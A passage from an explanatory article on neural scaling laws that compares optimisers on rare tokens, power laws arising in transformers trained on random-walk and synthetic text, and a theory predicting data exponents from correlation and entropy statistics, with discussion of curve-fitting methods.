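With the longer memory, Adam's bias almost disappeared, but Adam still fitted the chain less well than gradient descent, so underestimating rare tokens cannot be the only reason for the difference. The result doesn't contradict Kunstner and Bach's, because training ran for 20,000 steps on a small vocabulary, which gave gradient descent time to catch up. The experiment therefore compares the optimisers' final fit rather than their speed. Kar expects the bias to affect only extremely rare tokens when large language models train on millions of tokens per batch, but many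 more tokens when fine-tuning uses small batches.

Researchers disagree about whether sign descent also improves scaling exponents. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) found no improvement over gradient descent, but its fits were very noisy. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) derives a steeper fall in loss for sign descent when gradient noise is the main obstacle, and conjectures that Adam follows the same law. Muon, a newer optimiser, evens out the update across the directions of a weight matrix instead of across single weights. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Tan, 2025) reports that Muon learns rare classes better than Adam does.

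### Power laws from a random walk

Scaling laws might arise from power laws already in the data, such as Zipf's law. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this explanation on data without power laws, generated by random walks on their graph of 8,192 nodes. The edges were placed at random, and each neighbour was equally likely to come next. Every token has about 13 possible successors, all tokens are about equally common, and correlations fall exponentially with distance.

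Two-layer transformers trained on these walks still followed power laws. The mean exponent was 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data, so doubling the parameters roughly halved the gap above the irreducible loss, and doubling the data reduced it by 40%. Exponential curves fit worse, with a mean squared error about 7 times as large for parameters and 24 times as large for data. This is good evidence against an exponential, but other curves that flatten gradually might fit as well as a power law.

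Simple counting improves faster with data than the transformer does, with an exponent of 1 rather than 0.75. As in the earlier comparison of bigram and trigram tables, its estimation errors raise the loss by half the number of free probabilities divided by D, the number of tokens. For this graph, that is about 49,000/D nats, or 0.005 nats after 10 million tokens. A token's frequency cancels out because a rare token's row has fewer examples but also affects fewer predictions. Rare tokens therefore do not slow counting the way they slow gradient descent, as long as the data contain each transition many times.

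Limited storage capacity cannot explain the exponent for parameters. Even the narrowest network had more than a million parameters in its embeddings alone, while the graph has only about 107,000 possible transitions. For a given amount of data, all the networks trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones must have learned more per step. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that larger networks are easier to optimise, and that using the best optimiser for each size might remove this power law.

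The exponents vary between bigram datasets. They were 0.67 for parameters and 0.68 for data on a graph with 1,000 nodes, but 2.44 and 1.36 on one with 50,000 nodes and 2 million edges. A data exponent above 1 is better than counting achieves, possibly because all neighbours are equally likely. A network that has learned this regularity only needs to learn which edges exist. Making the transition probabilities unequal on the same large graph lowered the data exponent to 0.85.

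Adding power laws to the data made less difference. On a graph of about 8,000 nodes, in which a few nodes are very well connected and token frequencies follow a power law, the exponents were 0.82 and 0.74. This supports the conclusion that a transformer's loss can follow a power law even when its training data does not.

### From bigrams to real text

Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data more realistic in steps. They counted bigrams in 10 billion tokens of educational web text, dropped all pairs that occurred five times or fewer, and generated text from the remaining 33 million. For the next steps, they trained transformers with one and two layers on the same web text and sampled new text from them. Finally, they used the web text itself. They trained two-layer transformers on each kind of text:

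| Training text | Estimated entropy (nats per token) | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from bigrams | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Generated by a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Generated by a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text, same training settings | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Web text, standard settings and longer context | 3.18 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

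The entropy falls because richer text contains more patterns that help with prediction. The exponent for parameters also falls, mostly between bigram text and text from a one-layer transformer, so extra parameters improve predictions more slowly once the text contains more than bigrams. The exponent for data stays near 0.5. Text from a four-layer transformer gives nearly the same results as text from a two-layer one, perhaps because a two-layer network cannot detect the difference.

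The researchers describe the exponent for parameters as falling steadily all the way to real text, but the last drop, from two-layer text to web text, depends on the training settings. With the settings used for the other three kinds of text, the exponent is 0.50 for both two-layer text and web text. The web text exponent falls to 0.35 only with a different rule for scaling weights and learning rates, a larger batch, and a context of 100 tokens instead of 50.

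Even on bigram text, the data exponent is 0.55, well below the exponent of 1 for simple counting. Counting improves at that rate only once each transition has occurred many times. With 33 million transitions, many of them very rare, that takes far more than 33 million tokens, and until then counting would also improve more slowly.

### Predicting the exponent from the text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent for data without fitting any loss curve against the amount of data. Their theory extends Cagnetta and Wyart's argument that a small training set has the same effect as a short context window. The derivation has four steps:

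1. For every distance n, make a table of the correlations between all pairs of tokens. The largest singular value of this table measures its strongest pattern. Suppose that it falls as 1/n^c.
2. The pattern is detectable if 1/n^c is larger than the sampling noise, which falls as 1/√D. The longest usable context is therefore proportional to D^(1/(2c)).
3. Let H_n be the conditional entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens. Suppose that it approaches its limit as 1/n^h.
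4. If the model makes good use of all the context within its reach, its loss is about H_n at the longest usable n. Inserting D^(1/(2c)) for n gives a gap proportional to 1/D^(h/(2c)).

The data exponent is therefore b = h/(2c). It is larger when context reduces uncertainty faster (larger h) and when correlations stay detectable over longer distances (smaller c).

Step 4 requires the model to learn quickly within its usable context. Let u be the exponent with which its errors there shrink as data grow. If u is smaller than h/(2c), these errors dominate and the loss falls with exponent u instead. An ordinary n-gram table would learn too slowly, because it has too many contexts to fill. For transformers trained on TinyStories, u was larger than h/(2c) in every context length measured, up to 12 tokens.

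The correlations come from simple counts of token pairs. For the conditional entropies, Cagnetta and colleagues used the losses of well-trained transformers at each context length, much as Das and colleagues did to judge tree-grams. Llama-style transformers, Mamba and the infini-gram counting model gave consistent results, which suggests that h is a property of the text and not of one architecture. The measured values and the resulting predictions are:

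| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent h | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent c | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent h/(2c) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Exponent fitted to the 5 smallest training sets (95% interval) | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Exponent fitted to the 8 smallest training sets (95% interval) | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

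For TinyStories, ten times as much data should make the usable context 3.7 times as long and reduce the gap by 35%. The fitted exponents agree well with the predictions for both collections, although the TinyStories exponent falls to between 0.149 and 0.175 when the fit includes 12 training sets. Some decline is expected because the usable context eventually fills the model's window.

A second test looks at each context length separately. If the theory is right, the model's loss with n tokens of context, multiplied by n^h, should depend only on D/n^(2c). The rescaled loss curves for different n should therefore coincide, and for GPT-2-style transformers they did on both collections. This is stronger evidence than the match between two exponents, because one pair of values for h and c has to align a whole family of curves. The exception was Llama-style models trained on TinyStories, whose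 curves aligned best with c between 0.6 and 0.7, outside the measured range.

The evidence is weaker for WikiText, whose correlations do not follow a single power law. The researchers therefore estimated c from six points at distances of up to 32 tokens. They estimated h from only the first three context lengths, because the losses for longer contexts had not yet converged. In all their experiments, the usable context reached a few tens of tokens. Nobody has tested the formula on models with trillions of training tokens and windows of 100,000 tokens or more.

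### Can both explanations be right?

The random walks show that power laws can arise without linguistic structure, while Cagnetta and colleagues derive an exponent from that structure. Their theory is compatible with both results, because the smaller of u and h/(2c) determines how fast the loss falls. In a random walk, one token of context contains all the useful information, so longer contexts don't help and only u matters. On this reading, 0.75 is the value of u for that graph. In TinyStories, the network learns short contexts faster than it gains access to longer ones, so the loss falls at the rate h/(2c), which is set by the statistics of the text.

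The theory does not explain where u comes from. It also seems to conflict with the results for the sequence from bigrams to web text. Bigram text has no long-range dependence, so its loss should fall faster with data than that of real text. Barkeshli and colleagues found similar exponents for bigram text and web text, and the web-text exponents, 0.41 and 0.51, are about three times those for TinyStories and WikiText.

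Much of this difference may come from how the two teams fitted their curves. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate the irreducible loss E along with the exponent, and they warn that leaving E out makes exponents look much too small. For the Pythia models, leaving it out changed the exponent for parameters by nearly a factor of two. Cagnetta and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithm of the loss without subtracting E. Suppose that the true law has E = 2 and an exponent b = 0.5, and that the loss starts at 6. Each fourfold increase in data halves the gap between the loss and E, so the loss falls to 4, then 3, then 2.5. A straight-line fit between neighbouring points gives exponents of 0.29, 0.21 and 0.13, all well below the true 0.5.

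The prediction can still be correct over the range they tested, because they estimated h in the same way, from the entropies rather than from their distance to a limit. Both numbers then measure how steep the curves are over that range, and may not hold for much larger training sets. The two teams also used different text, tokens and networks, so fitting the same training runs both ways would show how much of the disagreement comes from the fitting method.
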